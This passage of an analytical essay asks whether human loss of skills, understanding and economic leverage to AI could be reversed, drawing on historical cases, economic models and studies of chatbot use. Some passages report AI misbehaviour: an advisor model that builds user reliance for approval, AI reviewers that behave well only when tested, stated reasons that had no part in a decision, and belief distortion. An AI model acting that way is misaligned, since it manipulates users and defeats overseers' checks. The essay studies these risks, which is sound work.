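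Casner and colleagues tested the pilots at one point in their careers, so they could not say how much skill each had lost or how quickly it would come back. In this group of studies, the people with the longest exposure were accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. Scientific American reports that when their employer no longer had the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

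None of these studies followed people who had clearly lost a skill to see whether they regained it. The Norwegian trial came closest, but it found no loss of skill. All the participants also had colleagues and teachers who still had the skill, so the studies provide very little evidence about a profession that has died out.

### Two crafts that people rebuilt

Hawaiians lost the skill of navigating the open ocean without instruments and later regained it. Polynesian sailors once crossed thousands of kilometers by reading the stars, the swell and the flight of birds, but by the twentieth century nobody in Hawaii could do it. In the 1970s a group of Hawaiians built a traditional voyaging canoe, the *Hōkūleʻa*, and found a navigator in Mau Piailug, from the small Micronesian island of Satawal, where a few people still practiced the skill. In 1976 he guided the canoe to Tahiti without instruments.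 He then taught a young Hawaiian, Nainoa Thompson, who navigated the same voyage in 1980 and later trained others.

A whole people had lost the craft, and one willing teacher was enough to restart it in less than ten years. This is roughly the kind of push that Battu's model requires. It worked because the craft had survived on Satawal, an island that the change had reached late. If every country handed the same work to AI at about the same time, there might be nowhere left where people still had the skill.

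Fogbank is a secret material that the United States used in some of its nuclear warheads and stopped making in 1989. When the government decided about a decade later to refurbish those warheads, it had few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left. Engineers built a new plant and reconstructed the old method as well as they could, but the product was not good enough. They eventually found that the material needed an impurity from one of the original ingredients, which the modern purification process removed. The original workers had never known that the impurity mattered, so even perfect notes from them would have left it out. Production resumed in 2008.

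Relearning how to make Fogbank was expensive, but it took years rather than centuries. The engineers had advantages that a disempowered population might lack. They were expert chemists and machinists in neighboring fields, had surviving samples to compare with their product, and were funded by a government with an urgent need. The two successes are also a biased sample, since people tell stories about crafts that came back and seldom notice the ones that vanished. Still, both cases suggest that a skill can sometimes be rebuilt after its last local practitioner dies.

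For the loss of skills to be permanent, the chance of recovering them would have to keep falling. It seems likely to fall until the last teachers are gone, then level off, because people could still learn from records and experiment. Rebuilding might then take several generations, but people would probably succeed if they kept trying. The loss could still be permanent if nobody was ever free to try, if the records decayed, or if people could not get access to them, which is a real possibility when AI systems run the archives.

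### Compulsory practice, AI tutors and school bans

The most direct remedy is to make people do some of the work themselves. Park, Kim and Han simulated a rule requiring people to do a fixed share of tasks without AI, with AI ability set at 0.9. With no rule, people's skill ended up at 0.159. A rule covering 20 percent of tasks, about one day in a working week, raised that to 0.305, and 40 percent raised it to 0.528. The 20 percent rule preserves 92 percent more skill, as the paper reports, but it still leaves people with less than a third of full competence. The simulation also assumes that AI can do only about 70 percent of tasks. If it could do nearly all of them, as in the scenario of gradual disempowerment, people would get less practice from the rest of their work, and the same rule would presumably preserve less skill.

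Aviation already tries to preserve manual skills to some extent. American regulators recommend that pilots spend more time flying by hand, and Inside Science reports that some airlines encourage pilots to turn the autopilot off occasionally. Pilots can also practice in simulators, where their mistakes hurt nobody. Simulators would be important for any profession whose skills had already declined, since few patients, for example, would agree to be operated on by an unpracticed surgeon working without AI.

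Compulsory practice costs money, though, and a firm that adopts it alone falls behind its rivals. A law could bind every firm in a country, and an international agreement could bind firms in several. People can pass such a law while they still have influence, but afterwards they would need the consent of whoever runs the institutions. They could still practice in their own time without permission, as chess players do, if they had the time and materials. This would keep a skill alive among a small group of enthusiasts, which may be enough for a later recovery.

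AI itself might replace the missing teachers. In an early trial with 274 participants, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* found that hints written by ChatGPT improved mathematics scores by 17 percent, compared with less than 2 percent for people who got no help. In the Turkish experiment, however, even the chatbot that gave hints prepared pupils for the exam no better than textbooks did.

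Judging by the gap between the two Turkish chatbots, how a tutor responds to a request for the answer seems to matter. The better one relied on solutions and lists of common mistakes that teachers had written, and a profession that has died out has nobody to write them. But the pupils were students with ordinary motivation. Adults who badly wanted to learn how to run their own tax office might get much more from a patient tutor that had read every manual. It could teach them only what somebody had recorded or what it could work out for itself, though AI can work out more and more. Whether people could trust such a tutor, or would be allowed one, depends on who controls it.

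New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks and devices in January 2023, but lifted the block that May. A ban protects pupils, at least during school hours, from the plain chatbot that did harm in Turkey, but it also deprives them of whatever a good AI tutor could offer. Its main value for recovery is that schools keep producing people who have learned to think through a problem unaided, which delays the point when nobody is left to teach the next generation to do so.

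But schools teach general skills, and people learn to assess taxes, treat patients or manage a budget mostly in their first years at work. In those years, firms give them simple tasks, which are the easiest to hand to AI. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who led the study of the accountants, told Scientific American that the next generation of programmers may not understand the foundations of coding well if they lack hands-on experience, and he expects the same in accounting and law. A school ban does not address this. To preserve a profession, someone has to keep hiring beginners to do work that AI already does better, and keep paying experienced people to correct their mistakes.

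## Loss of understanding

People have lost understanding when they can no longer tell what their institutions are doing, why, or what the alternatives are. This could happen even in a country where thousands of people know how to assess a tax return. Suppose AI systems wrote the tax code, chose whom to audit and revised both every week. An assessor could work through any single return by hand without learning why the tax office audited one town more than another, or what would happen if it stopped doing so. People might then win a vote to change course but not know which change to make.

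Few voters have ever understood how a central bank sets interest rates, but some people outside the bank do, and they disagree about it in public. When prices double, voters can listen to these critics and take a side. The loss of understanding is serious when nobody outside the AI systems can offer this kind of criticism. A few thousand people who understood might be enough to prevent that, though they would still have to get others to act with them.

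### Review that depends on more AI

AI systems can write laws, software and policy faster than people can read them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI-written regulation might come to suit machines better than people. A parliament reviewing such rules would have to ask another AI system what they did. Its members could not check the answer because they could not read the rules themselves, so they would not know which rule to change or whether a change had worked.

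The weak step in this argument is the claim that people cannot judge a reviewer whose work they cannot follow. Parliament could hide 100 known faults in the rules and count how many the reviewer found. If it found all 100, its true failure rate on faults of that kind would probably be below 3 percent, and people could establish this without knowing how it worked. But people can only plant faults they can think of, and an AI reviewer that could recognize tests might behave well only during them. The argument is strongest for faults that people could not recognize even if someone pointed them out.

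### Checking a result without understanding it

In mathematics, checking a proof can almost entirely replace understanding it. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent about four years on it and were still only 99 percent certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to write out the whole proof in a form a computer could check, and finished in 2014. A proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed logical rules, and the part of the program that applies the rules can be small enough for experts to inspect. AI systems now write proofs in this form too, so mathematicians can be sure of a theorem before anyone has followed the argument.

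People still have to understand what the theorem says, because a proof checker cannot detect that a formal statement means something other than what they intended. But they can do that with far less effort than it would take to understand how the computer proved it. The Kepler conjecture, for example, fits in a sentence, while its proof runs to hundreds of pages.

Researchers want more than certainty, however. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. The organizers worry that such authors could not explain why they studied a problem or what researchers should try next. They therefore require a 20-to-30-minute video of a human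 author explaining each paper. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Reviewers may also use AI, but STOC's *Call for Papers* makes them responsible for every review and decision.

The program committee has 99 members, who could watch every video once in about six to eight hours each. It is still practical to demand understanding in this field, at least while it has experts who can recognize a good explanation. But the rule is easy to get around, because an author could rehearse a script that an AI system wrote, and viewers can't question a recording.

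Checks on software are weaker. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, an Anthropic-owned program that runs JavaScript code, used Anthropic's model Claude to translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. The Russian-language news report *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026) says the translation covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. One agent wrote code, two looked for errors and another made corrections. Sumner estimated that three developers would have needed about a year. The translation added more than a million lines, which would take one person about 20 months to read at 300 lines an hour, a typical pace for careful review.

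The team relied instead on the old version's tests, all of which the new version passed on six platforms. Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objects that these tests had missed many bugs in the old code, so passing them could hardly show that a million unreviewed lines were sound. Kelley founded Zig and is not neutral, but tests do only sample what a program does. The translation introduced at least 19 faults, which the developers say they have fixed. Still, Anthropic was using the new version in its own coding tool by July, so the tests had evidently caught enough for the program to be useful.

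AI also proposed changes faster than the project dealt with them. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, counted 1,277 open proposals from Bun's AI agent on July 9 and 2,475 on July 27. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, found over 5,000 open proposals of all kinds in August, when the stable release was more than a month late. Piirainen also quotes Sumner's remark that most now come from "Claude prompting Claude". Sumner had written the first version of Bun alone and knew what its parts were for. The team also still had the old code, which they could compare with the new code or go back to. Both advantages will shrink if AI agents keep changing the program at this pace.

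A check can replace understanding if people can say beforehand what a right result would be and can test for it without trusting the system that produced it. Much of government does not meet the first condition. An AI-run tax office could prove that it had applied the tax code correctly to every return, but no test can settle whether the code is fair. Other results come too late to be useful. A pension reform, for example, may take 40 years to fail. A government can sometimes try two policies in different towns and see which works better without knowing why. But somebody has to think of the second policy, and people who rely only on checks may not know that an alternative exists.

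### Advice that people stop questioning

People can always ignore advice that they cannot check, at least in principle. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how they might stop doing so. In Oberman's example, someone asks an AI assistant for driving directions, finds that it is usually right and stops checking. A year later they follow it turn by turn and could not work out the route alone. In the model, *ε* is the share of a person's behavior that follows the advice, and it changes with every exchange:

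$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\varepsilon_t + \eta(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

Here *η* is how much a message builds reliance, and *δ* is how fast reliance fades. Flattering messages have a higher *η*. If every message has the same effect, *ε* settles at *η*/(*η* + *δ*). For example, with *η* at 0.04 and *δ* at 0.01, the person would eventually follow the advice 80 percent of the time.

An AI advisor might build reliance merely because its training rewards approval. Oberman assumes that people give higher ratings to an advisor they already rely on. In a numerical example where reliance does not fade, a message that builds reliance immediately lowers approval by 0.1 units because it is slightly less helpful. It also raises *ε* by 0.01, which adds 0.01 units of approval in every later round, though each round counts for 5 percent less than the one before. The first such message adds a total of 0.097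 in the later rounds of a 15-round conversation, which is less than the initial loss, but 0.102 in a 16-round conversation, which is more. With no limit on the number of rounds, the advisor's best strategy is to keep building reliance for 64 rounds, by which time the person follows the advice about 47 percent of the time.

A safety test before release would miss this, because reliance grows afterwards. Oberman shows that an outside limit on *ε* would restrict how much more control a person could lose, and that wiping the advisor's memory often enough would remove its reason to build reliance. Neither measure would undo what the person had already done on its advice, such as selling a house, or restore skills that had faded from disuse.

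In this model, reliance itself fades once the advisor stops encouraging it, as long as *δ* is above zero. If it fades by 1 percent a round, half is gone after 69 rounds. Reliance would be permanent only if whoever ran the advisor kept rewarding the advisor for approval, or if people had no other source of advice. Oberman had no data to estimate *δ*, and the model leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, as they often do with a good human advisor. It also covers only one person and one advisor. In a whole society, the officials who enforced a limit on reliance would be using AI advisors too.

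In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used Claude models to discard irrelevant conversations and rate the rest, from none to severe, for the risk that the AI would distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments for the user, or take over decisions that depended on the user's values. Over 95 percent of the ratings they checked were within one level of a human rater's. A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, and severe risks of the other two kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those about society and culture, and less than 1 percent of those about software.

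The researchers also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users had come to believe something false, and in 0.018 percent they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a partner a message written by Claude that they later regretted. The true rates are probably higher, since many users would not return to report a regret. Most of those who had adopted a false belief still held it, so they had no reason to try to recover from it.

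Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment higher than average, which fits Oberman's assumption about approval. However, Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to score responses during training and found that its scores neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers overall. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with such risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this was due to a change in Claude, in its users, or in the kind of user who leaves ratings. They also looked at each conversation separately, so they could not see whether a person's reliance grew over time or faded after a break.

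### No longer wanting influence back

People could understand that they had lost influence and not mind. Someone who grew up under an AI-run government would have no other kind to compare it with. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly noticed a similar problem among his colleagues, who tended to treat the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, so each generation accepted a lower standard than the last. People also learn not to want what they cannot have. The philosopher Jon Elster compared this to the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour.

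Relative disempowerment is the case in which people are most likely to be satisfied with being looked after. That satisfaction makes the loss of influence more likely to be permanent, because people who do not want influence will not look for a way to regain it. If living standards later fell, people would probably want influence again, though perhaps too late for it to help much.

Influence can return even to people who did not ask for it. Bhutan's kings gave up absolute power in stages, and the country held its first parliamentary elections in 2008, although many Bhutanese said they preferred royal rule. Voters have removed the governing party at every general election since. But this recovery depended on the kings wanting to hand over power.

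AI could also weaken the wish by feeding people's own beliefs back to them. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a loop in which an AI system learns what people believe, repeats it to them, and then learns from them again. Each person treats the AI's view as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own opinion. They therefore count the same evidence twice and become too confident. In a group of *N* − 1 people and one AI system, the loop takes over when

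$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

where *λ*₁ is how far the AI trusts each person's belief compared with its own, and *λ*₂ is how far each person trusts the AI's. With 100 people, it is enough for both to be slightly above 0.1. Below the threshold, everyone eventually arrives at the truth. Above it, chance errors in the early evidence grow until the whole group is certain of something false. A population could in this way become sure that people had always governed badly, or that nobody else wanted a change.

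Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, but the lock-in in their model can be reversed. Each person in the model also keeps a private estimate based only on their own observations, which becomes more accurate over time even while the shared belief goes wrong. If people stopped trusting the AI altogether, they would return to their private estimates at once. If trust only fell below the threshold, the error would gradually fade. Real people may be worse off, because someone who has learned about politics only through AI has no private estimate to return to.

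In a simulation of the loop, 100 copies of a small OpenAI model played members of the public, and the same model played an expert who summed up their views and reported back. They discussed four topics from an online debating forum, including whether population decline would be good for future generations. On every topic, opinions converged near one extreme. The simulated public received no new facts, and AI models instructed to trust an authority are poor evidence of how people would behave.

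The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues studied about 740,000 conversations that people had with OpenAI's models over a year. The range of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages narrowed among GPT-4 users but widened among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downward each time a new version replaced an old one. Among the most active users, the results on all six measures were in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues do not know what caused the drops, and people may have asked about fewer subjects without changing their minds about any of them.

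### Simpler rules, outside records and rival reviewers

The loss of understanding would be permanent only if repair kept getting harder. AI-written rules might well pile up, and the people who remembered simpler ones would die. But AI may also make complicated systems easier to replace. Sumner writes, in an account of Bun's translation into another programming language, that choosing a language was until very recently "a one-way decision" for a project like Bun (Bun, 2026). An AI system might similarly shorten a sprawling tax code, and people could compare the results of the old and new versions on millions of past returns.

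A legislature could also require that a trained person be able to apply every rule by hand. But simple rules are less precise, and a simple tax code would treat some very different households alike. An institution that competes with others may be unwilling to give up that precision.

Some laws already require decisions to be explained. American lenders, for example, must tell rejected applicants the main reasons. An AI system can give a convincing reason that had no part in its decision, but people can test for this. If a lender gives low income as the reason, the same application with a higher income should succeed. Running the test requires enough access to the system, which a law can guarantee only while people can still make and enforce laws.

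Checking an institution against outside records requires less cooperation from it. From 2007 Argentina's government greatly understated inflation in its published figures. Private economists and some provincial statistics offices collected prices themselves and found much higher inflation. The government fined several of the economists, but the alternative figures continued to circulate, and a new government overhauled the official statistics after 2015. People could see that the official figures were wrong without understanding how the statistics office worked. Independent price records would be harder to keep if AI systems handled nearly every sale and stored all the data.

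Rival AI reviewers could help people find faults they would otherwise miss. Suppose two reviewers each overlook 10 percent of the faults in a set of rules. Together they overlook only 1 percent if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10 percent if they make the same ones. The agents that looked for errors in Bun were copies of the model that had written the code, so they may well have shared some of its blind spots. Reviewers from competing companies would probably differ more, though they learn from much of the same text. People could reward a reviewer for each fault it proved in another's work, since they can often recognize a fault once it is shown to them. If the reviewers disagreed about something nobody could check, such as whether a law was fair, people would have to know enough about the alternatives to decide for themselves.

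## Loss of economic leverage

People may know exactly which law they want changed and still have no way to make anyone change it. Their chances depend largely on leverage, which is what others would lose if they withheld their work, money or consent. Dockworkers have a great deal of it because a port stops when they do. Taxpayers have it because a government that loses their money must borrow or make cuts. The argument that losing leverage would make disempowerment permanent has four steps:

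1. Those in power concede influence mainly to people whose work, taxes or service they need.
2. AI ends that need.
3. The need does not return as long as AI is cheaper than people.
4. Once people have lost their influence, those in power therefore never concede it again.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. "Mainly" allows exceptions, and over centuries a single lasting exception would be enough for people to recover. But if past exceptions happened only because rulers needed people in some less obvious way, AI might end those too.

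### Rulers who needed money

Charles I of England ruled without Parliament for eleven years from 1629, funding his government through old royal rights and a levy called ship money. In 1640 he needed an army to fight the Scots and could not pay for one, so he had to summon Parliament. By the following May its members had made him agree not to dissolve it without their consent. They regained their influence because the king had run out of money. He might never have summoned them if he'd had a large income that didn't depend on his subjects, such as revenue from oil.

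Charles Tilly found many bargains between rulers and their subjects in a thousand years of European history. As wars became more expensive, rulers had to raise more from their subjects, and those who could hide their money or refuse to pay got assemblies and legal rights in return. Where rulers could take what they needed by force, they often did, as Russia's tsars took grain and soldiers from peasants whom the law tied to the land. Being needed therefore gives people influence only if they can also refuse.

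In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply this reasoning to AI. Their title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and leave more of their people poor. They think that states and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons: people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. A government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax, and Silicon Valley companies did their programmers' laundry because programmers were hard to find. If AI earned the money instead, schools would bring the government no return. One objection is that parents will always want human teachers for their children. Drago and Laine reply that these wishes would matter little if nobody had a reason to fund the school.

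Drago and Laine also write that the curse is taking hold when other governments' accounts start to look like those of Norway, which gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, or Saudi Arabia, which gets 75 percent. In the average rich country, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in 2022. But Norway is one of the most democratic countries in the world, so the source of a government's money cannot be the whole explanation.

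### Low wages and lost leverage

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how AI could end the need for human work. It treats work as a collection of small tasks that differ in difficulty. In the model, people can do any task, while machines can do only those below a difficulty limit that keeps rising. Every task is necessary, so doing more of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another.

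Automation raises wages at first, because people can concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do, and those tasks hold up everything else. Wages collapse when too few such tasks remain to keep everyone busy. Some people then have to do work that machines can also do, and competition pulls everyone's wage down to what a machine would earn. If *K* is the amount of machinery and *L* the amount of labor, in units that do equal work, this happens when the automated share of tasks, *Φ*, passes

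$$\Phi = \frac{K}{K+L}$$

Korinek and Suh start with 4.6 units of machinery for each unit of labor, which puts the tipping point at 82 percent of tasks automated. Wages then fall to about 36 percent of their starting level. Building more machines raises the tipping point, so wages depend on how fast investment grows relative to automation. In a simulation where machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. Output then grows by 18 percent a year while wages stay flat.

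Workers in this model lose their pay before they lose their leverage. As long as even a few necessary tasks still require people, output would drop to zero if everyone stopped work, however badly paid they were. Once machines can do every task, a general strike would cut output only by labor's share of the combined total, *L*/(*K* + *L*). That is 18 percent with the starting amount of machinery, and 2 percent after about 13 years of growth at 18 percent. Workers could thus be poor but still indispensable for a period, and could use that to bargain for lasting rights if they acted together. In real economies, customers can do without many things, so workers' leverage would probably decline more gradually than in the model.

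American workers' share of income has already fallen well below the 60 percent that Kulveit and colleagues treated as stable. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War but began to fall in 2001. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports the record low. On a broader measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of all income in the third quarter, and International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is likely to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

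AI can't have caused most of this decline, which began two decades before AI systems could do much office work. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalization among the causes. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026), Roytburg reports that the economist Gregory Daco thinks even the recent productivity gains predate AI. But Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) names early effects of AI as one possible reason that output rose 1.7 percent in the second quarter while hours worked rose only 0.3 percent.

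Employers still need people, too. International Business Times reported in early December that weekly claims for unemployment benefits had dropped to their lowest level in decades. American workers are getting a smaller share of what they help produce, but a strike by all of them would still stop nearly everything. *Fed governor lays out 3 AI scenarios* (Gioino, 2026) describes one of the three scenarios Barr set out in February as having a huge population of "unemployable" workers. The second step of the argument is still a forecast.

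### States that live on oil

Oil states are the closest example of how rulers behave when they don't need their people's taxes. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil tended to be less democratic, even after accounting for differences such as income and religion. He suggested that their governments used oil money to keep taxes low, buy support and pay for police and soldiers.

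In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that countries with oil may differ from others in ways that would have made them autocratic anyway. So they followed each country over time, in some cases from 1800, and found that countries did not generally become less democratic as their oil income rose. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that oil began to harm democracy only in the 1970s, when governments took over the oil companies and started keeping most of the profits. If they are right, an average that includes the earlier decades would hide the harm. Their explanation also fits the first step of the argument better than Ross's original one, because oil frees a ruler from taxpayers only if the ruler gets the money.

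People in some oil states have regained influence, which bears more directly on whether such a loss is permanent. Nigeria's army handed power to an elected president in 1999, when oil provided most of the government's revenue, and in 2015 a sitting president lost an election and left office. Mexico's ruling party lost the presidency in 2000 after 71 years, at a time when about a third of public revenue came from oil.

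Kuwait's history is more mixed. Before oil, its rulers depended on merchants for loans and customs duties, and in 1938 the merchants forced the emir to accept an elected council. He dissolved it within months. Oil revenue meant later emirs no longer needed the merchants' money, yet Kuwait elected a parliament in 1963. Emirs suspended it from 1976 to 1981 and from 1986 to 1992. The second restoration followed Iraq's invasion, during which the exiled ruling family promised to return to the constitution because it needed Kuwaitis' loyalty. In 2024 a new emir suspended parliament again.

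A ruler who does not need taxes may still need people's loyalty, especially that of soldiers and officials. President Suharto of Indonesia had oil money but still depended on his ministers and generals, and he resigned in 1998 after mass protests because they would no longer support him. Oil states therefore do not show what would happen if rulers could also do without their people's work and service, as they could with sufficiently capable AI. The oil states that democratized weaken the first step if it is only about rulers needing people's money, but not if it is about rulers needing people at all.

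Some oil-rich rulers also provide for people without giving them influence. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had a little over $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who attribute generosity like Oman's to rulers' fear of revolt. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would still work against a state with advanced AI. They also point out that a ruler who gives in under pressure can later take the concession back, as Kuwait's emirs have done.

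Norway avoided the resource curse, but it was a stable democracy with an honest civil service decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already quite democratic did not. This is encouraging evidence that people who still have influence can keep it, but it offers little guidance on how to regain influence after losing it.

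### Groups with little to withhold

Retired people do little paid work, and governments spend heavily on their pensions and health care. Few politicians dare to cut these benefits, although the first step of the argument implies that retired people should have very little influence. About three-quarters of Americans over 65 vote in presidential elections, compared with about half of those under 25. At least as long as elections decide who governs, the legal right to vote gives retired people leverage, because parties need their votes whether or not they produce anything.

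Disabled Americans had less economic leverage. A 1986 survey found that two-thirds of those of working age had no job. Four years later Congress passed the Americans with Disabilities Act, by 377 votes to 28 in the House and 91 to 6 in the Senate. The act banned discrimination against disabled people and required employers and businesses to make reasonable adjustments. Protests helped, but so did sympathy among legislators. Senator Tom Harkin, who introduced the final bill, had a deaf brother, and several other leading supporters had disabilities themselves. Other legislators knew that they or their children could become disabled at any time.

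Māori tribes relied more on the courts. In the 1860s the New Zealand government invaded the Waikato region and confiscated over a million acres from the tribes there. In 1986 Parliament passed a law to set up state-owned companies, which included a clause forbidding the government to act against the principles of its 1840 treaty with Māori. The following year the Court of Appeal used that clause to stop the government from transferring land to the companies until it had found a way to protect Māori claims. Ministers wanted the transfers to go ahead, so the ruling gave Māori bargaining power. In 1995 the Waikato tribes received an apology, along with land and money worth 170 million New Zealand dollars.

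Māori recovered only a small fraction of what they had lost, and it took more than 130 years. Someone writing in 1960 could reasonably have called the loss permanent, but legal promises can still be worth having after lying dormant for a very long time. Parliament probably did not mean to give Māori a veto over a major reform, but the judges took the clause it had enacted seriously.

All three groups dealt with people who could lose an election, feel ashamed or imagine themselves in the group's place. The Waikato tribes could appeal to judges and to a majority that had power over the government. If humanity as a whole had lost its influence, no powerful human majority would be left to persuade. People would have to rely on the few who still owned or directed AI systems, or on AI-run institutions that followed old laws and responded to argument. Whether the institutions did so would depend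 on their goals. The first step of the argument is false as a general law of history, but most of the exceptions depended on people who still held power and could be persuaded to help.

### Living on capital

People who lost their jobs to AI could still have economic leverage through what they own. Shareholders can dismiss managers, landlords can refuse to sell, and investors can take their money elsewhere, all without working. If people owned the AI systems and data centers, their consent would still be needed after AI had replaced their labor.

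Most people own too little to keep their influence through wealth. The poorer half of American households holds about 2.5 percent of household wealth. Drago and Laine expect people who own capital when AI replaces labor to keep a permanent advantage, because money could then buy talent directly and talented people without money could not overtake them. In their example, a person's importance in the future might come from an uncle who once worked at OpenAI. A few owners might retain influence while nearly everyone else lost it.

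Even the owners could slowly lose theirs by spending. Suppose that people spend a fraction *c* of their wealth each year, while every other owner reinvests everything, and that all capital earns the same return. If *h* is the capital that people own and *a* is the rest, then after *t* years

$$\frac{h(t)}{a(t)} = \frac{h(0)}{a(0)}\,e^{-ct}$$

The rate of return does not affect the ratio of people's holdings to the rest, because it raises both equally. If people spend 3 percent of their holdings a year, the ratio halves every 23 years, and after 200 years it is 0.25 percent of its starting level. When people own only a small part of all capital, their share of the total falls at practically the same rate. If they began with 90 percent of all capital, they would own half after 73 years and about 2 percent after 200, even if nobody took anything from them. This would be a comfortable form of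 relative disempowerment, since at a return of 5 percent they would be about 55 times as rich as at the start.

Norway's oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. The government aims to spend about 3 percent of it a year, a cautious rate meant to ensure that it never runs out. The fund could last forever at this rate and still become a negligible share of the world's capital if the rest grew faster.

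The calculation assumes that some owners never consume. Nearly all capital today ultimately belongs to people, governments or charities. If a company owned by people reinvests all its profits, the new capital also belongs to them, and people's share stays at 100 percent however much they spend. Their share would fall only if AI systems came to own property, a possibility that Kulveit and colleagues mention, or if AI-run foundations held capital for no human owner. Governments could forbid both. That would preserve people's ownership but not necessarily their control, because shareholders who could not understand what AI managers were doing might approve whatever the managers proposed.

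The church in medieval England was an owner of this kind. It never died, never divided its land among heirs and seldom sold any. Edward I restricted gifts of land to it in 1279, but it still held perhaps a quarter of the country by the 1530s, when Henry VIII closed the monasteries and took their estates in about five years. Centuries of accumulation had not protected the church's land from seizure, but ordinary people got very little of what the king took.

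A tax could undo the decline less violently. Suppose that a government taxed non-human capital at 1 percent a year and gave the proceeds to people, who continued to spend 3 percent of all their wealth each year. Whatever people's share of wealth was at the start, it would settle at the tax rate divided by the spending rate, or one-third. A population that owned nothing would have 20 percent after 35 years and 30 percent after a century. The same tax would work as well in 500 years as it would today. However, the state would have to be willing to collect the tax, and people would then depend on the state.

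### When people might be needed again

The third step assumes that AI stays cheaper than people at everything that matters. Drago and Laine note that a country can run out of oil but not of AI, so a government relying on AI would have no reason to prepare for needing its citizens again. But technology has sometimes made governments need their citizens again. Drago and Laine cite work by McInnes and colleagues on the ancient world, where bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could afford bronze weapons. Iron was common enough to arm whole populations, and power spread more widely as mass infantry replaced the charioteers. There were exceptions, such as Assyria, whose kings ruled as despots over large armies with iron weapons.

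In one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, human labor becomes scarce again without any new technology. AI quickly automates a large part of all work and wages collapse, but a long tail of difficult tasks still requires people. Firms keep building machines until those tasks limit production, and wages are rising again by about the ninth year. If this tail exists, the loss of leverage ends by itself, even though AI is as cheap as before. But AI systems now do work that many people would have placed in that tail a few years ago. Korinek and Suh also find that a scarce resource such as minerals can make wages collapse even if some tasks always require people.

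Governments could reserve some work for humans by law. New Jersey has forbidden drivers to pump their own gasoline since 1949, which keeps attendants in work. In 2025, Illinois banned AI systems from providing therapy and reserved that work for licensed professionals. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs", citing priests and judges as examples, and conclude that enough of them could keep wages growing even if machines were able to do everything.

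Their equations also give a rough idea of how many reserved tasks would be enough. The table uses their settings and assumes that machines can do every task but that the law reserves some for people. It shows output and wages once firms have built all the machines worth building, as multiples of their starting levels.

| Tasks reserved for people | Output | Wages | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
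| 20% | 3.4 | 3.0 | 58% |
| 10% | 12 | 9.8 | 52% |
| 5% | 47 | 35 | 50% |
| None | grows without limit | 0.36 | falls towards zero |

Workers eventually do best with a small reserve, because the rest of the economy grows so much. But reserving only 5 or 10 percent of tasks leaves more than 82 percent automated, so wages collapse before the new machines arrive. Reserving 20 percent avoids the collapse. All these results assume that the economy can't do without the reserved tasks. A law that reserved unneeded work, such as pumping gasoline for drivers who could do it themselves, would support some workers' wages but give them no leverage.

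Competition makes such laws expensive. A country that reserved 10 percent of tasks would end up with 12 times its original output. But a rival of the same initial size that reserved nothing and grew by 18 percent a year would pass that level in about 14 years, and after 30 years its economy would be about 18 times as large as the first country's. The first country's people might not mind until the rival outbid them for energy or threatened them with its army. New Jersey can keep its gas station attendants because drivers rarely cross a state line to fill up. But American railroads, which agreed in 1937 to keep a fireman on their diesel locomotives even though diesels had no fire to tend, lost much of their freight to trucks. In 1963 an arbitration board let them eliminate most of those jobs.

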